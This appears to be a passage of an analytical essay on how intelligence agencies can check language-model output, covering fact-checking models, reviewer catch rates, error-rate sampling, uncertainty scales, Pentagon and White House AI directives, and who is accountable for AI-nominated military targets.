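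A program can do a first round of checking. In *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) trained a small model to judge whether a document supports a sentence. It was right about 75% of the time, averaged over supported and unsupported sentences, which was close to GPT-4's result at a tiny fraction of the cost. If such a checker examines 1,000 claims, of which 20 are unsupported, and gets 75% of each kind right, it will flag 15 unsupported claims and 245 sound ones. Reviewers then read 260 claims instead of 1,000, but they never see a quarter of the unsupported ones. Newer checkers are probably better, but they also have to find rare errors among many sound claims.

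### Asking a second model

A second model can also look for reasoning errors or omissions that source checking would miss. McAleese and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tested this on computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Their model found more bugs than human contractors paid to review code, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with the model found about as many bugs as it did alone and made fewer false reports. Code is a favourable case because programmers can often run it to settle a disagreement, which analysts can't do with a claim about a ship's cargo.

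Because models tend to make the same mistakes, disagreement between them is more informative than agreement. In the earlier example, two models were each right on 80% of questions and their errors had a correlation of 0.5. They would disagree on about 21% of questions, and a person who checked only those would see about 64% of the first model's errors. That is a large share for about a fifth of the work, but the second model would give the same wrong answer in the remaining 36% of cases, making those errors look confirmed.

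Pan and colleagues warn that an extra AI stage that receives no new information only reprocesses the same evidence and may lose details. A checker is therefore more useful if it receives something the first model lacked, such as the original Arabic instead of a translation, or a ship's past movements.

Questioning the same model again may achieve little. In a preliminary study for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT and could then challenge it with follow-up prompts, such as asking why it might be wrong. They kept their original answer in 44 of 47 cases. The sample was small, and most of ChatGPT's first answers were already right.

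### Do explanations help?

The experiment with the fictional chatbot also tested explanations. The last column of the table is a projection that assumes people would have behaved the same way if the chatbot had been right 90% of the time.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Users' accuracy, chatbot 50% right | Users' accuracy, chatbot 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
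| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, but they still raised overall accuracy because acceptance of right answers increased more. With an accurate tool, an office that counts every error equally would therefore want explanations, while one that mainly fears a single disastrous error might prefer to show only sources.

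The experiment used questions that most people get wrong without help, which is why wrong answers seemed so plausible and why every figure in the last column is below 90%. With a chatbot that accurate, the participants would have done best to accept every answer.

Some wrong answers came with explanations that contradicted them. One answer said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Only three of the twelve questions produced such a contradiction, and better models may produce fewer.

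### Making analysts judge first

An agency can also hide the tool's output until the analyst has recorded her own view. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who had to record a provisional finding before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to agree with it, whether or not it was right. The procedure therefore reduced the AI's influence without making people better at telling good advice from bad. It didn't lengthen the task, but radiologists have to look at the X-ray anyway. An analyst who has to read 500 pages before opening a summary loses most of the summary's benefit.

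*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) also had participants judge first, in an aircraft task like Horowitz and Kahn's. The participants were members of the public and cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and they had 7 or 10 seconds for their first answer. Defense One (2026) reports that the cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow the tool when it was wrong, and more likely to check its confidence indicators. West Point had made AI a special subject of study in 2024–25, which may have helped, but cadets also differ from the public in many other ways. Because everyone judged first, the comparison doesn't show whether judging first protected them.

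### Planting errors

Airport security software sometimes adds the image of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray picture of a real bag. If the screener reports it, the software displays a message that it was a test. Supervisors can see how many test images each screener misses. An intelligence agency could test its reviewers in a similar way, by changing a name or a quantity in a machine-written summary and seeing whether the reviewer notices.

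This would let the agency estimate its reviewers' catch rate. In the earlier calculation of expected loss, whether the new tool was better than the old filter depended on that rate. Suppose the agency plants 50 errors and the reviewers find 40. Their catch rate is 80%, though with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 90%. If they also found 24 real errors, there were probably about 30 in total, and they missed about 6.

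That estimate is accurate only if planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. A swapped date is probably easier to find than a hallucination that fits the rest of the account. The tool's own past mistakes would make more realistic tests, but the agency has only the ones somebody caught, which may also be easier to spot than the ones everyone missed.

Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) tested several remedies for people's tendency to miss rare targets, and most failed. A short burst of searches with many targets and immediate feedback did help, and people continued to do well afterward, when targets were rare and feedback had stopped. Reviewers might therefore benefit more from a short drill at the start of a shift than from occasional planted errors, although this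 evidence comes from searching pictures and may not apply to reading reports.

When real errors are rare, testing reviewers throughout the day requires many planted ones. If one statement in 1,000 is wrong and the agency wants reviewers to meet an error in every 100, it has to plant about nine errors for every real one. A planted error, such as an invented missile part, could also end up in a released report as false intelligence, so the tests belong in a copy that software deletes before release. A reviewer who has found dozens of planted errors may also dismiss a real one as another test.

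### Running the old and new systems side by side

Before replacing a filter, an agency can run the old and new filters on the same incoming documents for a few months while analysts continue to rely on the old one. In the earlier example of 10,000 documents, reviewers would read the documents that either filter flagged, at most 600, and learn that the new filter found 85 important ones and the old filter found 40. If the agency tested the filters on separate batches instead, reviewers would have to read several thousand discarded documents to estimate that difference.

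The trial can't show what both tools missed, so reviewers should also read a sample of the documents that neither flagged. They should judge the documents without knowing which tool flagged them. To measure catch rates, the agency needs a second stage where its ordinary reviewers check each tool's output at their normal speed. During the trial, the agency pays for two systems and its reviewers have up to twice as much to read.

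Even a careful trial of this kind measures only documents found and errors caught, while an agency ultimately wants better decisions. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of research on AI tools that analyse public information, found no paper that had measured whether the tools made decisions faster or more accurate.

### How many cases show that an error is rare?

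Suppose an agency wants to claim with 95% confidence that a tool is wrong less than once in 1,000 cases. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An error-free check supports the claim if *n* is large enough to bring that chance down to 5% when *p* is 1 in 1,000.

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 3 / p*

To claim with 95% confidence that a tool's error rate is below 1 in 1,000, an agency needs to check about 3,000 cases and find no errors. At ten minutes a case, that takes 500 hours. If the agency finds one error, it needs to check about 4,700 cases in total and find no others. For a rate below 1 in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 cases with no errors.

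Good tools often fail this test. A tool that is wrong once in 2,000 cases meets the standard, but it has a 78% chance of making at least one error in 3,000. The agency should plan for a sample larger than the minimum or accept a weaker claim.

The calculation also assumes that the checkers notice every error. If they catch only 80%, the required number rises to about 3,750. It also assumes that the cases are independent, but claims from the same report often aren't.

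A larger sample doesn't help if the next crisis is unlike the cases in it. A war brings new place names, weapons and code words, and opponents change their habits. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which machine-learning models got worse over time in 91% of cases, as new data differed increasingly from their training data. Those models were much simpler than language models, but the cause applies to both. A model's confidence can become unreliable at the same time, according to earlier research discussed in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, so abstention may fail when the agency needs it most.

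Well-known past cases can make a test too easy. A language model asked to assess the evidence on Iraq's weapons as it stood in 2002 was probably trained on reports of what inspectors found in 2003. A fair test needs events that happened after the model was trained, or secret material that was not in its training data.

Pan and colleagues recommend concentrating some tests on conditions in which failure is likely, such as corrupted data, broken software connections and deliberately misleading documents. These tests reveal weaknesses that 3,000 routine cases might never expose. But they don't produce an error rate for ordinary work, because the tester has chosen unusually hard cases. The agency also has to repeat the relevant tests whenever it changes the model, the model's instructions or the documents the model searches.

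### Telling decision-makers how uncertain a judgement is

Some errors will survive all these checks, so the people who act on a report need to know how much doubt remains. Hughes and colleagues wrote their study at the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of Britain's Alan Turing Institute, for the electronic spying agency GCHQ and the government's Joint Intelligence Organisation. They consulted 30 analysts and other officials, then presented 16 senior officials with an invented election security crisis that included intelligence from a fictional AI system.

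The senior officials were much more sceptical of the AI-based intelligence than they usually are of other sources. They trusted AI more to detect an event than to explain its cause, and they thought its output could justify an investigation but not, on its own, high-stakes action. One said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision." Knowing that researchers were watching may have made them more cautious. They also knew that AI had produced the intelligence, whereas the officials who planned to board the Chinese ship apparently did not.

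Hughes and colleagues recommended standard wording for AI-related uncertainty, technical details on request, and short expert briefings before important decisions. They also proposed that analysts use a model's test results to rate its accuracy and past consistency, then merge the two ratings into one. A single rating would suit a busy minister, but it would describe the tool's overall performance rather than the reliability of a particular claim. A tool that is right 98% of the time would earn a high rating, and its rating would be the same when it misidentified a cargo.

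A year later, the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) set out two scales for British reports. One assigns words to probabilities, so that "likely" means roughly 55% to 75% and "highly likely" roughly 80% to 90%. The other rates the soundness of the evidence and analysis as high, moderate or low. Neither this guidance nor the analytical standards published on the same day mentions AI, so they don't supply the wording that CETaS had asked for. The probability scale is still useful for AI-supported reports. In the earlier example of a ship's cargo, each of the three steps was 80% likely to be right, which counts as "highly likely", but the conclusion was only 51% likely to be right, which is below the range for "likely".

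Readers don't always understand such scales as their designers intend. The National Intelligence University, which educates American intelligence officers, notes that confidence levels confuse both analysts and their readers, partly because agencies define them differently. Dreslin and Baweja (2025), in *Yes, No, Maybe So*, describe a test where analysts responded slightly more to probabilities in words than to visual displays, but interpreted every format inconsistently. It was still unclear how analysts interpret the uncertainty that a language model reports, and they had designed a study of this but not yet run it. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) examined more than 60,000 probability estimates by nearly 2,000 national-security officials, the kind of people who receive these reports, and found overconfidence.

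### When checking uses up the time saved

Hughes and colleagues warned that checking AI output by hand could end up "eroding any gains in timeliness". For example, the Pentagon agent cut part of a reporting process from 20 minutes to 90 seconds, but it saves no time if its output needs 18.5 minutes or more of extra checking.

Suppose an analyst takes 4 hours to write a report that makes 20 claims. With a language model she can write it in 30 minutes, but checking each claim against its source takes 10 minutes, or 3 hours and 20 minutes for all 20, so the tool saves her only 10 minutes. If the report's conclusion depends on five of the claims, she could check just those, and the tool would save her 2 hours and 40 minutes. The other 15 would go out unchecked, and if each is independently 98% likely to be right, there is a 26% chance that at least one of them is wrong.

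## Which tasks should be handed over, and who decides?

Checking used up most of the time saved in the last example because the analyst had to open a source for every claim. Checking how a tool sorted documents is much quicker, while checking a target it proposed may take longer than the work the tool replaced. An agency therefore has to decide task by task. It should ask how easily a person can check the output, whether the agency can undo a decision based on it, and how soon an error becomes visible.

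| Task | Checking the output | Undoing the decision | When an error shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage of a backlog | Quick for the documents selected, slow for the rest | Possible while the agency keeps the documents and they still matter | Within minutes for a false positive, perhaps never for a miss |
| Translation | Easy for a linguist, almost impossible for anyone else | Possible if the original stays attached | When somebody who knows the language reads the original |
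| Drafting an assessment | Slow for each claim, very hard for omissions | Partly possible, but readers may already have acted | Often after months or years, sometimes never |
| Nominating a target | Requires fresh evidence, such as a recent photograph | Impossible after a strike | Often only after the strike |

Triage of a backlog is the easiest task to hand over. Suppose an office collects 100,000 messages a week, of which 1,000 matter, and has time to read 2,000. If its staff read messages in order of arrival, they would find about 20 important ones. If a tool ranked the messages and one in five of the top 2,000 mattered, the same staff would find 400. They would still leave 600 important messages unread, down from 980 without the tool.

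The office still needs to learn what the tool ranks too low. It could read the top 1,800 messages and pick the other 200 at random from the rest. It would then miss about 40 more important messages a week, because the random 200 would contain only one or two. Over a year, though, the random samples would turn up nearly 70 important messages the tool had ranked too low. That might be enough to show that the tool keeps missing one kind of message, such as those in a particular dialect.

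The case for using a tool to select messages is weaker where people already read everything. If an office reads all 500 cables that arrive from embassies each day, a tool that picks out 100 of them will create misses that didn't exist before. Some misses also can't be undone. If somebody finds the message about Yusuf's parts only on Friday, the shipment will already have reached the port.

Translation is harder to check, since an analyst who doesn't know Arabic can't tell a good translation from a bad one. She can compare it with a second machine translation, but both may contain the same mistake. Machine translation is still very useful for deciding what a linguist should read. If 5,000 messages arrive each day and the linguists can translate 200, analysts can read rough machine translations first and send the linguists the messages that their reports will rely on. The linguists should start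 from the original recording, so that the machine translation doesn't influence theirs. If the database keeps only the English, nobody can correct a wrong translation later.

Some parts of drafting an assessment are easier to check than others when a model does them. If the model shortens a paragraph, the analyst can compare the result with her own text. If it lists a general's past postings, she can check each one. But if it writes the key judgements, she may not know for years whether they were right. A sensible division would leave the key judgements to the analyst and have her write them before she sees the model's draft, although this would give up some of the time the tool could save.

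Nominating targets is the worst task to hand over to AI. A tool can suggest places that deserve a closer look, but putting one on a strike list requires evidence that the tool didn't use. Software is better suited to looking for reasons not to strike, such as a school on a public map. The danger is that commanders will treat a target as cleared when the software finds no such reason.

These ratings can change when someone uses an output for a new purpose. The answer about the Chinese ship's cargo was a reply to one analyst's question that later became grounds for a boarding. An agency could reduce this risk by labelling each output with the use someone has checked it for, such as "machine translation, for searching only", and requiring a new check before anyone uses it for anything else.

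### The case for speed

The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, argues bluntly for moving fast in the AI strategy it issued on 9 January. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that systems don't reliably do what people intend. He wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. He also created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute, and he listed testing and certification among the areas where he wants obstacles removed. One of the strategy's seven main projects will develop AI agents for tasks from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution", the steps between finding a target and striking it.

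The Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy is its third in four years, according to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026).

The case for adopting AI quickly is stronger than the memorandum's tone might suggest, because an agency that waits keeps making the errors of its old system. By 2023, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery and maps, was taking in 70,000 new data points a second, or about 6 billion a day, according to The Cipher Brief's *Sustaining Decision Advantage*. Many of them may be trivial, but people can look at only a tiny fraction. The foreword to the British study by Hughes and colleagues warns that without AI the agencies risk "drowning in data" and failing to spot new threats.

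Accurate analysis can also come too late. The Cipher Brief cites Sherman Kent, a founder of American intelligence analysis, who thought analysis was useless if it arrived after the decision it was meant to inform. Political and military leaders can now buy satellite pictures, intercepted signals and AI-based analysis from private companies. If the official report takes three weeks, those leaders may use a commercial product that follows no tradecraft standards. So an agency that rejects a flawed tool can't assume they will wait for something better.

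In the earlier comparison of two filters, the new one missed 45 fewer important documents in each batch of 10,000. If a batch arrives every week, waiting six months to adopt it means about 1,170 more misses. But when acting on a false positive did serious harm, the new filter's expected loss was 990 units higher per batch, so adopting it six months early would have added about 25,700 units of loss. Adopting the same tool quickly is therefore a good policy for an analyst's reading list but a bad one for raids. For the reading list, the office can use the new filter while testing it, because analysts can read everything either filter flags during the trial.

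The 30-day rule is much harder to defend for high-stakes work. Showing that a model's error rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 checks, provided none of them finds an error. Three people working full time could just about finish those checks in a month, and they would have tested one version of the model on one task. An agency could give its office staff the new model immediately and keep the older, tested one for intelligence reports. Hegseth's memorandum leaves little room for that, since he wrote that the department can't work with models that are "months or years old".

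The strategy's measures of success may also discourage checking. The Department of War will track how quickly offices deploy AI, how much they use it and how it affects missions, and will base future funding mainly on use and effect. An analyst who spends a day discovering that a summary is wrong will make the speed figures worse. The effect on missions could include whether reports turned out to be right, but that is far harder to count than use or speed.

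### Can a tool steer the analysis before anyone draws a conclusion?

Cautious writers in the CIA's journal worry more about how a tool shapes the analysis before a draft exists than about false sentences. Suppose a chemical plant abroad has stopped working and an analyst asks a model for possible reasons. The model suggests an accident, a shortage of raw materials and routine maintenance. She investigates all three carefully, and every sentence in her report has a sound source. But the owners have moved production to a hidden site, a possibility the model didn't list. Checking her sources won't reveal this error, because the report never mentions the hidden site.

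Martin's account of intelligence as delegation helps show why this matters. A model used for triage or translation mostly helps an agency observe on a decision-maker's behalf. An analyst who lets a model choose the hypotheses also hands it some of the interpretation, and the decision-maker may not know.

In *Judgment Under Tempo*, Edmondson, a senior analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence, makes a related argument about digital systems in general. He thinks platforms that reward speed and easily readable output gradually make deep understanding and restraint harder to sustain. He adds that these pressures rarely cause an immediate error. That is plausible, but it makes the claim hard to test, since an office that has seen no errors could be either safe or slowly getting worse.

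Colleagues, editors and search engines also influence analysis, and for decades keyword filters kept some material from ever reaching analysts. A shared language model differs mainly in scale. A supervisor with a fixed idea affects one team, whereas a model that thousands of analysts use may suggest the same three explanations to all of them. An agency could measure the effect by giving two groups the same files and having one use the model from the start while the other first writes down its own explanations. If the second group considered a wider range, that would be some evidence that starting with the model narrows the explanations analysts consider.

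One contributor to the journal recommends five remedies: disclosing what AI contributed and which prompts the analyst used; requiring dissent and devil's advocacy, in which a colleague argues against the conclusion; using several models alongside human judgement; training analysts in AI's limitations; and keeping audit logs to examine after mistakes.

Disclosure probably brings the most benefit for the effort. It takes a few minutes, and readers of the report on the Chinese ship would have learned from it that a chatbot had identified the cargo. Disclosing the prompts can also reveal a leading question, such as "Which of these items could be nuclear components?" Devil's advocacy should help with missing hypotheses, provided the colleague starts from the evidence and hasn't seen the model's list. Using several models will help less than it seems to, because models from different companies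 often make the same mistakes. Training is worthwhile but can't be the main defence, because the doctors in Pakistan followed planted errors even after 20 hours of it. An audit can explain an error only after somebody has noticed it.

The same contributor worries that junior analysts will learn less if a model replaces some of their exchanges with mentors. This effect wouldn't show up in a trial lasting a few months, but an agency that hands over most of its drafting could have few people in ten years who can tell a good draft from a bad one.

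### What the rules ask of an AI-drafted report

American analysts work under Intelligence Community Directives 203 and 206, which predate today's language models. Directive 203 sets nine tradecraft standards. Three of them require analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods, explain how uncertain their main judgements are, and separate information from their own assumptions and judgements. Directive 206 requires them to cite their sources so that readers can trace the information.

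Suppose a model drafts the sentence "The ship is carrying parts for nuclear weapons" from a cargo manifest and an intercepted call. Directive 203 would require the analyst to present this as a judgement, because it appears in neither source, and to explain how likely it is and how much confidence she has in it. If the model gives a 90% confidence figure, she can't just copy it, because her confidence should depend on the quality of the evidence and reasoning. The model was arguably part of her method, and if so she should disclose it. But an analyst who thinks of the model as a kind of word processor could read the standard differently in good faith, so a new edition of the directive ought to specify whether analysts must disclose their use of models.

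Under Directive 206, she would cite the manifest and the intercept, but the citations wouldn't prove that she had read either. The Cipher Brief warns that tradecraft can become a "performative" exercise, and a language model makes it easier to appear to follow the standards without doing so. The article objects that relevance to decision-makers comes fifth among the nine standards, on the sixth page of an eight-page document. Moving it up might speed up reports, but it wouldn't help a reader judge whether an AI-drafted report is true.

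A more specific rule existed for a while. In October 2024, the Biden administration issued a national-security memorandum on AI, NSM-25, and an accompanying framework that barred agencies from issuing intelligence reports based solely on AI output unless they gave readers enough warning to recognise them as such. The word "solely" left a large gap. An office could have argued that the report on the Chinese ship was exempt because a person had asked the question and sent out the answer.

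That framework has very probably lapsed. On 5 June 2026, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which rescinds and replaces NSM-25 "and associated guidance", according to *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* describes the change more narrowly, as revoking "certain restrictions" from the Biden years. The false report on the ship went out in the spring, so the framework may still have applied then.

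NSPM-11 orders agencies to adopt AI faster but also sets safeguards. According to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*, agencies must test their systems for security and reliability, among other things, and the systems must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum also calls for a new policy on how national-security agencies govern AI. An agency could therefore have to show that its drafting tool generally works, which is different from showing that a particular report is correct.

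*Trump signs ‘historic directive’ on AI in National Security Enterprise* (Gokmen, 2026) reports that agencies must ensure that nobody can modify an AI system the armed forces depend on unless the change is approved first. This could stop a developer from changing a model without the agency's knowledge and making its earlier tests obsolete, a problem that ordinary testing misses. But the protection will be weak if officials automatically approve each update to meet the Pentagon's 30-day deadline.

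British rules require more record-keeping. An analyst who noted the evidence for and against the judgement about the ship, as the 2025 standards require, would probably notice that she had no evidence to record for "nuclear". But she could follow those standards without telling readers that a model had drafted the text. Hughes and colleagues concluded in *Communicating trust and uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence* that the office producing an assessment remains responsible for evaluating the accuracy and error rates of the AI it uses. Their conclusion is research advice to the British government, and it is a sensible basis for a rule.

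None of this helps a reviewer who doesn't know what the model was given. ExecutiveBiz's *Legion's Daniel Suitor Talks AI in the Intelligence Cycle* describes an analyst who pastes only the body of a report into an AI system. Only the analyst knows what was left out. Suitor, a former government targeting analyst, wants five things to stay attached to a report at every hand-over: the customer's original question, the background of the sources, the evidence for and against each judgement, earlier judgements on the subject, and a record of which AI suggestions the analyst accepted or rejected. His company sells AI systems to intelligence agencies, so he has a commercial interest in such requirements. The list is still good, and a small office could record most of these items in an ordinary document.

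### Does a signature settle who is responsible?

Officials often answer worries about AI by saying that a person will make the decision. Lakshmi Raman, the CIA's chief AI officer, says critical decisions and risk assessments stay with people, according to GovCIO Media's *CIA’s Future Relies on Human-AI Collaboration, CAIO Says*. In the statement Gokmen quotes, the White House promises "clear lines of accountability" under the chain of command.

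There are good reasons to make a named person responsible for every decision. Nobody can discipline or court-martial software. An officer who must answer for a strike has a motive to examine it closely, and Congress and the victims' families know whom to question. Without a named person, each party can say another was responsible, as happened when Palantir and the users of Maven had different ideas about who checked the age of the data.

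But investigators can't tell from a signature whether the person who signed could have noticed the mistake, only whom to question. Small Wars Journal (2026) argues that commercial platforms can help determine what appears on the screen before anyone decides, including which data are left out and which targets look urgent. An officer who sees a list of ten targets can reject one, but he can't easily ask about the school that the screen labels as a naval building.

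How much an approval adds can be calculated from how often the reviewer approves right and wrong nominations.

*Odds of being right after approval = odds before × (share of right nominations approved / share of wrong nominations approved)*

Suppose a tool nominates 1,000 targets, of which 900 are correct. An officer with a few seconds for each approves 99% of the correct ones and 95% of the wrong ones. His approved list contains 891 correct targets and 95 wrong ones, so it is 90.4% correct, compared with 90% before his review. A second officer has time to examine recent photographs, and approves 95% of the correct nominations and 10% of the wrong ones. Her list contains 855 correct targets and 10 wrong ones, so it is 98.8% correct. Both officers signed off on their lists, but only the second officer's review makes much difference to the people who live near the targets.

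The second officer's review also rejects 45 real targets and takes far more time, which her superiors control. If they demand ten times as many approvals a day, she will have to work the way the first officer does, and it would be unfair to hold her alone responsible for the result. The Israeli officer who spent about 20 seconds on each of Lavender's names was working under a policy that someone else had approved.

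Whoever controls a part of the work should be responsible for it. The official who adopts a tool should answer for how well the agency tested it and how many reviewers it has. The company should answer for limitations it knew about and didn't disclose. An analyst should answer for the checks she had the time and documents to make, and a commander for the decision itself, including any warning he waived. Annett and Giordano, in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, see the Pentagon's adoption of commercial models as a reconfiguration of decision-making authority. If they are right, the officials who choose the models and set the pace are already making part of each later decision, and the record of that decision should name them too.

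An agency can test whether its officers are checking a tool's nominations by counting how many they refuse. If a tool is right 90% of the time and an officer has approved 2,000 nominations in a row, about 200 of them were probably wrong. If the tool's accuracy is unknown, a long run of approvals could mean that the tool is excellent or that the officer has stopped checking. The agency could find out which by planting a few errors in a copy of the nominations that can't reach the strike list.
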